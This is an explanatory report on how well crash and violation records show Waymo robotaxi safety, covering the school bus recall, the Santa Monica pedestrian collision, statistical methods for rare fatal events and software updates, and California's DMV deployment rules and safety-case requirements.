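Waymo's vehicles also continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December, and that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations.

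The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order changes, examined a case from January 12, 2026, in which a robotaxi passed a school bus that was loading students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the robotaxi stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant mistakenly answered no, and the car drove on. In the bus camera's footage, this looked like the earlier violations, even though a person had made the mistake.

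Waymo said in January that its performance had improved materially since the update, but Austin's counts up to then are too small to confirm it. The district counted five passes in the roughly five weeks of classes between November 20 and mid-January, when the old rate would have produced seven or eight. If the rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

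Later evidence is mixed. The NTSB added another Austin pass, on March 25, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 passes in the school weeks since then. If Waymo's statement is complete, the cars have improved a great deal.

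NHTSA's finding does not contradict that. The period after the fix was about four times as long as the period between the faulty release and the fix, so it could contain most of the incidents even if they had become rarer. But Austin's published count grew by only about half a dozen between late November and the end of March, so NHTSA probably knows of many incidents that the district has not published. The agency marked the total as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

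### Comparing the crash rate with the violation count

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. On the same streets, Waymo's cars were illegally passing a school bus more than once a week. Both figures can be right because nobody had been hit, so the illegal passes did not count as injury crashes.

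Twenty-four passes without a collision are weak evidence that the passes were safe, because they are consistent with a chance of collision as high as 14 percent per pass. The real chance is surely far lower, but 24 passes are too few to show how low. Waymo argues that its sensors kept scanning for people while its cars passed the buses. That is a fair point, since a distracted human driver who misses the stop arm may also miss a child.

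Peña also said that Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers. People do commit most of the violations. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on January 12, and the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. That is about 195 a week over a 36-week school year, and Waymo's 1.5 a week was just under 1 percent of that.

Whether that is good or bad depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. If they made up 2 percent of the vehicles that did, they broke the law less than half as often as other vehicles, but if they made up 0.2 percent, they broke it about four times as often. The lower share seems more plausible, because NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars that October, and they were spread over several cities.

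NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's public figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" is too vague to use and may include moving buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, so the company has at least tried to compare its cars with human drivers.

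One robotaxi's failure is also stronger evidence about the rest of its fleet than one person's violation is about other drivers. Austin's 7,000 passes involve many drivers with different reasons, and a ticket may change the behavior of the driver who receives it. The district's transportation director credited a recent fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders. Waymo's cars all run the same software, and the company estimated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The Cruise crash was likewise evidence of what Cruise's other cars would do in the same situation. A fleet ten times as large would pass about ten times as many buses until someone corrected the cause.

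Shared software also makes faults quicker to correct. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and no one could correct 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But someone has to notice the pattern first. Waymo's engineers say they identified the fault in October from a rise in such events. The public learned of it from a video in Atlanta and cameras on Austin's buses.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

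A Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. She had minor injuries. Unlike the school bus violations, this was a collision. Waymo told NHTSA about it the same day and filed the required crash report on January 28, the day NHTSA opened an investigation.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a student got out of the last of five cars queuing beside a school and ran between two of them into the road, where a Waymo car hit her. The car had been traveling at 17 miles per hour. The speed limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Waymo says the car braked to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

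Waymo's comparison covers the reaction after the girl appeared, and it seems to assume that the modeled human driver was going the same speed as the robotaxi. NHTSA is investigating how the car drove before she appeared. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

A rough calculation shows that a slightly slower approach would have avoided the collision. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that braked equally hard from 15 miles per hour, starting at the same point, would have stopped before it reached her. This does not prove that 17 was too fast, since it was well under the limit. But a system can react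 faster than any person and still approach a line of cars dropping off children less cautiously than a good driver would. Waymo's crash rate counts the collision as one pedestrian injury whatever NHTSA decides.

### Blocked roads and emergency scenes

In December 2025, a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the missing signals caused Waymo's robotaxis to freeze and block other cars. Drivers can usually get around one human driver who hesitates at a dark signal, but many robotaxis responding to the same outage in the same way can block several intersections at once.

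San Francisco's fire department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones and interfering with its work, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Officials in Austin told reporters that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting there in March 2026. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, lists this among several cases in which the cars had trouble with emergencies. Such a delay can harm a patient several streets away, and a crash database would not connect that harm to the robotaxi.

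These events became known through officials and bystanders, so nobody can say how often they happen. The immobilization reports that California has required since 2026 should give a partial count for that state. The new rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Local officials can mark an area to avoid, and the company must direct its cars out of it within two minutes, as Inside Global Tech explains. That would help more at an hour-long fire than with an ambulance that needs to pass immediately.

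### Freeway construction zones

In May 2026, Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, saying it needed to improve how they handled construction zones. It announced the pause on May 21. SFist (2026) reported that around the same time, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of severe weather and cars driving into flooded areas. It had issued a recall over the flooding problem two weeks earlier. Service on surface streets continued elsewhere while the company updated its software.

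On November 17, after Waymo had returned to California's freeways, the DMV ordered it off them again as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) says the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Waymo's main safety comparison leaves out freeways, so even crashes in the work zones would not have changed its headline figure. The May pause reflects well on Waymo, which gave up a useful part of its service because of how its cars were driving. The November order suggests that the software changes were not enough, as with the school buses.

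### Whether many miles should outweigh single incidents

Supporters of driverless cars reply that dramatic cases mislead. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of state road safety offices, made this argument when the IIHS study appeared in July 2026. He said in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people should judge the cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not overreact to a viral video or an isolated incident. He added that human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads.

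He is right about how often Waymo's cars hurt people. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes that Waymo had recorded by June 2026, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. One more would barely change that comparison. The national news also covers a robotaxi that passes a school bus but not the five other vehicles that pass the same bus.

The argument is much weaker for the school buses. The IIHS data end in December 2024, eight months before the release that caused the fault, and they would have left out the passes anyway because nobody crashed. Cameras on every bus in the district recorded the passes week after week. Those records were consistent data, and they pointed to a fault that Waymo could fix. Following Adkins's principle would mean collecting such data everywhere, along with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

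A low average crash rate is also a poor reason to leave a known fault unfixed. Waymo could stop for school buses and still run its service, and it recalled the software while its pedestrian record was excellent.

### Traffic violation notices in California

Before July 1, 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car, because a citation had to go to a licensed human. When a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of San Bruno officers in September 2025, they had nobody to cite. Police can now issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the company, which must respond within 72 hours. The DMV reviews the incident and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it doesn't fix the problem. The notice carries no fine comparable to a driver's ticket. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026), Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little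 to a large company, and that what matters is what happens after the notice.

The notices could supply a record of violations that end without a crash, but no public count of them seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, four and a half months after they began. If the DMV publishes one, readers could divide it by the mileage that companies now report and see whether a company's rate of notices rises after a software release. The new rules also require companies to report their own breaches of traffic law. These reports could be more complete than the notices, because the cars record their surroundings and police see only a small part of their driving.

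A comparison with human drivers would be harder. Ticket counts depend on where police patrol and what they enforce, and officers may watch robotaxis more closely than other cars, or ignore them because the paperwork is unfamiliar. A low ticket count would not show that robotaxis obey the law, either. In Austin, the bus drivers had reported none of the passes, and the district found them only when it reviewed its video.

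## How far a record reaches: rare events, new software and new places

Crash rates and violation counts describe past driving. When a company asks for wider permission, regulators also have to predict how often its cars will kill people, which happens too rarely to measure quickly, and how the cars will drive with new software or on unfamiliar streets.

### Miles without an event

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles and nobody has died. Its true death rate may still be fairly high, because a dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *R*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is very small. To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *R*, the fleet must drive so far that a fleet with rate *R* would have stayed free of deaths with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*)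 equal to 1 − *C* and solving for the distance gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*.

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet needs roughly 3/*R* miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation famous in a 2016 report. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Salako and colleagues, gives the rate they used, the American traffic death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. The table applies the same formula to more common outcomes, using human benchmarks for injuries from Waymo's hub and IIHS figures for fatal crashes.

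| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Vehicle in a fatal crash, IIHS areas | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Death, national rate for 2013 | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Even a perfect record over these distances shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement of 20 percent takes far more driving, 4.97 billion miles by RAND's estimate. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by about 6.6 by chance, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

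The fleet would still have only an even chance of passing, because its actual count could easily exceed 43. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 11 billion miles. A fleet that is much safer than human drivers needs far fewer miles, because the difference between the two counts grows faster.

### Fatal crashes in Waymo's record

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles do not show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, even though the total is close to the RAND figure of 275 million. That figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category.

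Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This IIHS rate is about twice the RAND rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes for Waymo through December 2024. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average over the same 50 million miles, and none about a third of the time. Waymo's hub counts any later deaths under "serious injury or worse", a category with about three crashes by June 2026. So at most about three could have been fatal, unless police reports that Waymo was still waiting for add more.

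| Fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | Total miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.8% | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3% | 286 million |
| 3 | 15% | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo would fall just short of 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate. A few more weeks without another would take it past the 286 million miles it needs, but that should not change anyone's mind much. A company that checks its total every week and announces a result as soon as it passes that threshold will pass it by luck more than one time in twenty.

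The human rate of 2.2 is also probably too high for the streets Waymo used. The IIHS researchers excluded freeways but kept other fast roads. About 20 percent of the human crashes in their data were on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and none of Waymo's were. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. The human figures also include motorcycles, whose riders are much more likely to die in a crash. If the right human rate were half as high, one would expect only three fatal crashes, and even a record with none would barely reach 95 percent confidence.

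Other evidence makes a lower death rate likely, although it does not measure that rate. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 95 percent below its benchmark. Its cars do not speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. When the company reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had started each one with its software, the software avoided all of them.

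### What prior evidence can add

The zero-event formula uses only the miles driven, but engineers already know something about a car before it reaches the road, from design, review and simulation tests. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the driving record. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible death rates, called the prior, and updates it as miles accumulate.

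People might be able to defend a statement such as "we are 90 percent sure that this system meets its safety goal", but few can justify a whole distribution, with a separate probability for every rate above and below the goal. When the record contains few or no deaths, any details the assessor invents can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference spares the assessor from inventing the details of a prior distribution. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) adapted it to driverless cars from earlier work on systems such as nuclear protection software. The assessor states a goal *ε* for the death rate and a confidence *θ* that the car meets it. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

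For a record without deaths, the worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal, with probability *θ*, or its death rate is barely above the limit *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. A car that only just fails is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)].

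Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal at a hundredth of that. The first and last rows below are their results for 95 percent confidence, and the middle row follows from the same formula.

| Confidence before any driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Someone who starts undecided needs about as many miles as in the RAND calculation. Someone who starts 90 percent confident needs only a quarter as many, but most of their final confidence then comes from what they already believed. The driving only moves the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

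The result therefore depends mainly on whether the 90 percent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning could partly justify it, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods. The record of similar systems that passed similar checks would also help. But they concede in the 2019 paper that nobody yet knows how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

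A goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers is also far beyond anything Waymo's injury record suggests. Lowering the goal to five times safer, with the same 90 percent confidence, would only increase the miles the fleet needs from 69 million to 86 million.

#### After one death

A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. The assessor also has to state the lowest possible death rate, which is above zero because a tire can burst even on a car with perfect software. Zhao and colleagues use one death per 10^15 miles. Under the worst prior, a car that meets its goal is then almost incapable of killing anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car misses its goal. By their formula, the requirement with 90 percent initial confidence rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

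Much of that increase comes from the assumed minimum. Raising it to one death per 100 billion miles would cut the requirement to about 710 million miles. The calculation also counts a death caused by a drunk driver in another car the same as any other. An assessor could reasonably count only the deaths that the automated car contributed to, but would then need a human rate counted the same way. Either way, Waymo cannot claim the 69-million-mile result, because its record includes at least one death.

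#### Missing detail

Being cautious at one step does not guarantee a cautious conclusion. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that decides whether to let a driving system's plan go ahead or step in. In 50,000 decisions, it raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

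An assessor who tries to use an incomplete log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Driverless-car records have similar gaps. Public crash files don't include the decisions that led to each crash, and the old disengagement reports often did not distinguish dangerous mistakes from takeovers by a nervous safety driver.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. If a company replaces the software after 100 million miles, the record from those miles covers a system that is no longer on the road.

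In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo (2020) listed every contact in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix in 2019, nearly all of it with a safety driver. To find out what would have happened without the safety drivers, they reran each takeover in simulation with the software the car had used that day. They warned that the results described Waymo's 2019 system, not its latest version. They did not rerun the events with newer software because its developers had already learned from those events, which would have made the comparison misleading.

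Zhao and colleagues tried to extrapolate from the trend of improvement in 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. They fitted eight models that engineers use to predict how software becomes more reliable as developers fix faults, and checked each model's past forecasts against what happened next. Several models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction for these biases, the better models gave similar medians of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

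The authors consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for safety claims. A model can predict well through fifty software updates and still miss the one that makes the car worse, because nothing in the data changes until the new version fails. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault into a fleet with an excellent injury record.

#### Carrying miles across an update

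Conservative Bayesian inference can count an old version's miles as partial evidence for the new version's safety. The assessor states a confidence *φ* that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence by the method described above.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
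|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 percent already requires 19 million miles. With a doubt of 20 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the calculation for the old version started with 90 percent confidence in its design, while the calculation for the new version starts with only the claim that it is no worse. The old miles don't rule out the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it worse. A company that also had direct evidence for the new version's design would need fewer miles.

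A company should be able to explain why an update cannot have made the car more dangerous. This is easier for a small map change than for a retrained model that predicts what every other road user will do.

### Does pooling hide anything?

Waymo's hub combines the miles from every driverless release and every generation of hardware. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, and that dividing the record into small pieces would leave too few crashes in each. It also points out that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine several manufacturers' systems.

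That comparison supports pooling as a way to learn whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. Pooling is less helpful for deciding whether the next release is safe. Waymo says it approves each release through its own safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash record to check that process. This is a sensible use of a pooled record, because if dozens of releases pass the same review and the injury rate stays low, the review is probably catching most faults that would injure people often.

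Waymo's published totals allow one test of pooling. An example on the company's hub uses an earlier count of 34 airbag-deployment crashes over 71.1 million miles. The count had reached 79 by June 2026.

| Period | Miles (millions) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 71.1 | 34 | 0.48 | 71% lower |
| Since then | 200.2 | 45 | 0.22 | 86% lower |
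| All | 271.3 | 79 | 0.29 | 82% lower |

The rate fell by about half, and chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. The human benchmark barely moved, so a shift toward safer streets is unlikely to explain the drop. Waymo sometimes revises its methods and may have changed which crashes it counts. If it did not, the pooled figure makes the recent fleet look worse than it is.

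However, the test compares two long periods that each cover many releases, so a bad release that ran for a few weeks would be hard to detect in either. If an update doubled the recent rate of airbag crashes, the fleet would have to drive roughly 40 million miles on it to have a good chance of showing the increase. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in October 2025, this would take about 20 weeks. Waymo found and corrected the school bus fault faster than that by looking at specific events.

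Outsiders can't tell the releases apart in the crash reports. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) found only three software labels in 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, and one of them covered about 99 percent of the reports. Waymo installed many updates under that label, including the faulty one and its fix. If Waymo published mileage and crashes by release, outsiders could at least check the releases with enough miles.

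### From old cities to new ones

A company entering a new city can cite its record elsewhere, and so far Waymo's injury record has carried over fairly well. Its rates in five cities range from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. Differences that large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the true rate were the same everywhere.

Waymo has driven fewer miles in Atlanta than in any of the other four cities. The combined rate from those four predicts about six injury crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where it had seven. The same method predicts 14 for Austin, where Waymo had 11.

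The percentage reduction carries over less well. In the other four cities combined, Waymo's injury crash rate was about 84 percent below the human rate. The same reduction in Phoenix would have meant 28 injury crashes, but Waymo had 52. The reduction was smaller there because human drivers in Phoenix have fewer injury crashes per mile. A company should therefore not promise 82 percent fewer injury crashes in a new city. In a place with the average American rate of police-reported injury crashes, corrected for underreporting, Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be only about 62 percent below the human rate.

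Five cities are also a small and favorable sample. Waymo chose where and when to launch, and presumably avoided places where it expected its cars to struggle.

### An insurer's discount

Insurers have to put a price on this uncertainty, because they set rates for a new city before the cars have driven there. Jang's paper adapts a standard insurance method, called credibility theory, to driverless fleets. It gives a city's own record a weight *Z* and gives the average of all cities the remaining weight:

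*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*), and estimated rate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate.

Here *w* is the distance driven in the city, and *K* depends on how much crash rates vary between cities compared with the noise within each city. Jang's weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record gets half the weight. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles, counting every crash that companies had to report under the federal rules in force since June 2025.

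| City | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate | Weight on own record | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's high rate hardly affects its estimate, which seems wise because the mileage used to calculate that rate is probably too low. Jang divided the recent miles among the cities according to their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, which gives too few to a city where service started late. By Waymo's figures, Austin had about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, more than Jang estimated for the whole eleven months. Austin's true rate was probably closer to 6 than to 10.

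#### A city with no miles

A new city has no record of its own, so the simple formula would give it the average. Jang instead gives more weight to the records of cities that resemble it. A machine-learning model compares streets, population, land use and past fatal crashes, and produces a similarity *S* between 0 and 1 for each pair of cities. In the simplest case, with one comparison city, the new city's estimated difference from the average is *S* times the comparison city's difference, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining uncertainty is √(1 − *S*²) times what it would be for a city unlike any in the record.

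Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87. San Francisco's crash rate is 25 percent above average, so the formula gives Boston a rate about 21 percent above average, or 6.8 crashes per million miles. About half the full uncertainty remains. Given Jang's estimate of how much cities vary, Boston's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.7 to 9.8. This simplified version leaves out the uncertainty about San Francisco's own rate, so the actual range is wider.

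Jang's published median estimates are 1.18 for Boston, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami, all far below 2.90, the lowest rate in any city where Waymo drives. The likely cause is that the formula for new cities omits the term for the software version. For the version in nearly all the reports, that term multiplies the crash rate by about six. Restoring it gives roughly 7.2 for Boston, 6.0 for Denver and 4.2 for Miami, which are believable. An insurer who used the published medians would charge far too little.

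The similarity score has also not yet been shown to improve predictions. Jang removed each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Using some information from other cities while allowing for differences between them worked far better than assuming a single rate everywhere. But the model with similarity scores did no better than one that treated all cities as equally alike. Jang estimates that showing an advantage would take about twelve cities, if the scores capture what makes a city risky for a driverless car. The scores are based on street maps and crashes involving human drivers, so they could miss something that causes problems only for an automated system, such as an unusual way of marking roadworks.

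### Freeways and weather

Moving from one sunny city to another is a much smaller change than moving onto freeways or into snow. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison with human drivers. A car at 65 miles per hour has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy as one at 35, so a mistake can do far more harm. Waymo's cars came off freeways in 2026 because of trouble with construction zones, which suggests that a good record on city streets may give no warning of a problem on freeways.

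The records have a similar gap for bad weather. In 2020 Waymo's driverless cars around Phoenix did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms, according to Schwall and colleagues. The IIHS sample includes only two Waymo crashes on wet roads, and nobody has published how far the cars drove in the rain. Waymo says none of its current cities gets appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor its human benchmark covers winter driving, and reweighting the existing miles cannot fill that gap.

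A fleet can quickly build a new record for common outcomes. If Waymo's usual injury rate held in a new city, two to five million miles there would probably be enough to show that it was below the human rate. Showing the same for deaths would still take well over 100 million miles, so a regulator has to judge the risk of deaths long before the local record is large enough to help.

That is an argument for expanding in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that bases the size of each stage on the confidence gained from the previous one. In a simple version of this reasoning, after one million miles without a serious crash, someone with no prior opinion about the crash rate should expect a 50 percent chance that the next million miles will also be free of one. The chance of getting through the next ten million without one is only about 9 percent.

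## How regulators use the record to grant or withdraw permission

California requires companies to expand in stages. Under the April 2026 rules, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to open a driverless commercial service. Before moving to the next stage, it gives the DMV its mileage, its crash reports and a description of its safety case. The DMV uses these to decide whether the risk is reasonable, but the rules set no maximum crash rate.

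### Minimum test mileage

The minimums below come from the California DMV's testing rules and its deployment rules (*Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*). The company must drive the required miles on public roads throughout the operational design domain it is applying for.

| Permission sought | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
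| Driverless commercial service | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles without a driver |
| A new area, road type or similar change | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Heavy vehicles are mainly trucks over 10,000 pounds, which California excluded before the new rules, according to the law firm Covington's note *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A truck company may drive up to 80 percent of each required mileage total in other states if it gives California the same reports on those miles. Makers of light vehicles have no such allowance, so a robotaxi company can't count miles driven in Phoenix toward the 50,000-mile requirement.

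### What 50,000 miles can prove

The distance, 50,000 miles, is short. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover it in 50 days. In October 2025, Waymo's whole fleet was driving that far about every four hours.

The IIHS estimates that human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. An average driver would have an 82 percent chance, e^(−0.203), of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse fleets.

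| True crash rate | No crash in 50,000 miles | No crash in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rate in the IIHS study (1.28 per million) | 94% | 53% |
| Human rate (4.06) | 82% | 13% |
| Twice the human rate | 67% | 2% |
| Five times the human rate | 36% | Almost zero |

A fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers would have a two-in-three chance of finishing its 50,000 miles without a crash. It would be much less likely to finish the longer distance for trucks without one, although the human crash rate in this table comes from urban non-freeway roads and would be wrong for a truck on a highway.

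The condition proves less than this suggests, because the company has to drive the distance but doesn't have to avoid crashing. In the first stage, a safety driver also prevents some crashes, so a clean record shows how well the system and the driver did together.

Fifty thousand miles can show more about frequent events. At the rate Nuro reported for 2025, one disengagement every 646 miles, a company would have had about 77 disengagements over that distance. At Zoox's rate, it would probably have had one or none. Companies now report system failures instead, under a narrower definition, but an immature system should still have enough failures and hard stops in 50,000 miles for the DMV to notice. The DMV can therefore use the condition to identify a system that is plainly not ready, but not to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

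The mileage requirement also makes the company drive the streets it wants to serve, which should reveal map errors and unusual junctions, and it gives local authorities time to prepare. Before driverless testing, the California DMV requires the company to tell those authorities which roads it will use, at what hours and with how many vehicles, and to train first responders. The mileage clause includes no reason for choosing 50,000. The requirement makes the most sense as a guarantee that the DMV will have some local evidence.

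### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument about what a driverless system will do, and the record of the fleet's past crashes is one piece of evidence in it. Waymo says that the figures on its hub do not establish that its cars are "safe enough", and it relies on its safety case for that judgment.

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will not pass a stopped school bus. It would divide this into smaller claims: the car recognizes the flashing lights, it stays stopped until they go off, and a remote assistant answers questions about the bus correctly. It would then give evidence for each claim, such as test results for every software release and training records for the assistants. In 2025 new software made Waymo's cars drive on after stopping, and in January 2026 an assistant gave the wrong answer to such a question. A reviewer with this kind of argument could have questioned both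 points in advance, while the injury rate did not reveal either problem.

Under the California DMV's testing rules, the company's argument has to show that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and its description must cover five areas. Functional safety covers parts that fail, while safety of the intended function covers a system that works as designed but still misjudges a situation. The other three are cybersecurity, operational safety and artificial intelligence safety, which covers risks specific to machine learning. For driverless vehicles, the company also has to state the average and maximum delay on the link between a vehicle and its remote assistants, which no crash file contains. It may add its expected fleet size and a list of likely hazards, but the rules don't require them.

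The California DMV receives a description of a company's safety case, not all the evidence behind it, so its decision depends heavily on how well the company argues. The DMV explains that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous" and that there is no single standard for automated driving to check it against. Companies therefore name the standards and methods they used.

The adopted rules also omit a useful way to check a company's safety argument against its record. California DMV's marked-up draft includes wording that would have required "safety performance indicators", measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true. For the school bus claim, an indicator could be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses, with a threshold at which the company must act. The adopted definition leaves these indicators out. A company may still use them,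 but the DMV cannot count on finding them in the description.

People outside the DMV see even less. A company must publish its plan for working with first responders, but the clause on safety cases only requires it to give the description to the department. A resident of a city that Waymo is about to enter can download the company's crash counts and recalculate the rate, but has no comparable way to check the argument that is supposed to justify the launch. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a complete safety case would contain trade secrets and might help someone attack the system. Those reasons are much weaker for the main claims and the measurements that test them, which a company could publish without revealing how its software works.

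### Review and approval

An application to run a driverless service includes the test mileage, the past year's federal crash reports, and every hard-braking event and immobilization that year. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is incomplete, and it may consult outside experts about the safety case. The $3,275 processing fee would not pay for much expert time, so a thorough review needs other funding.

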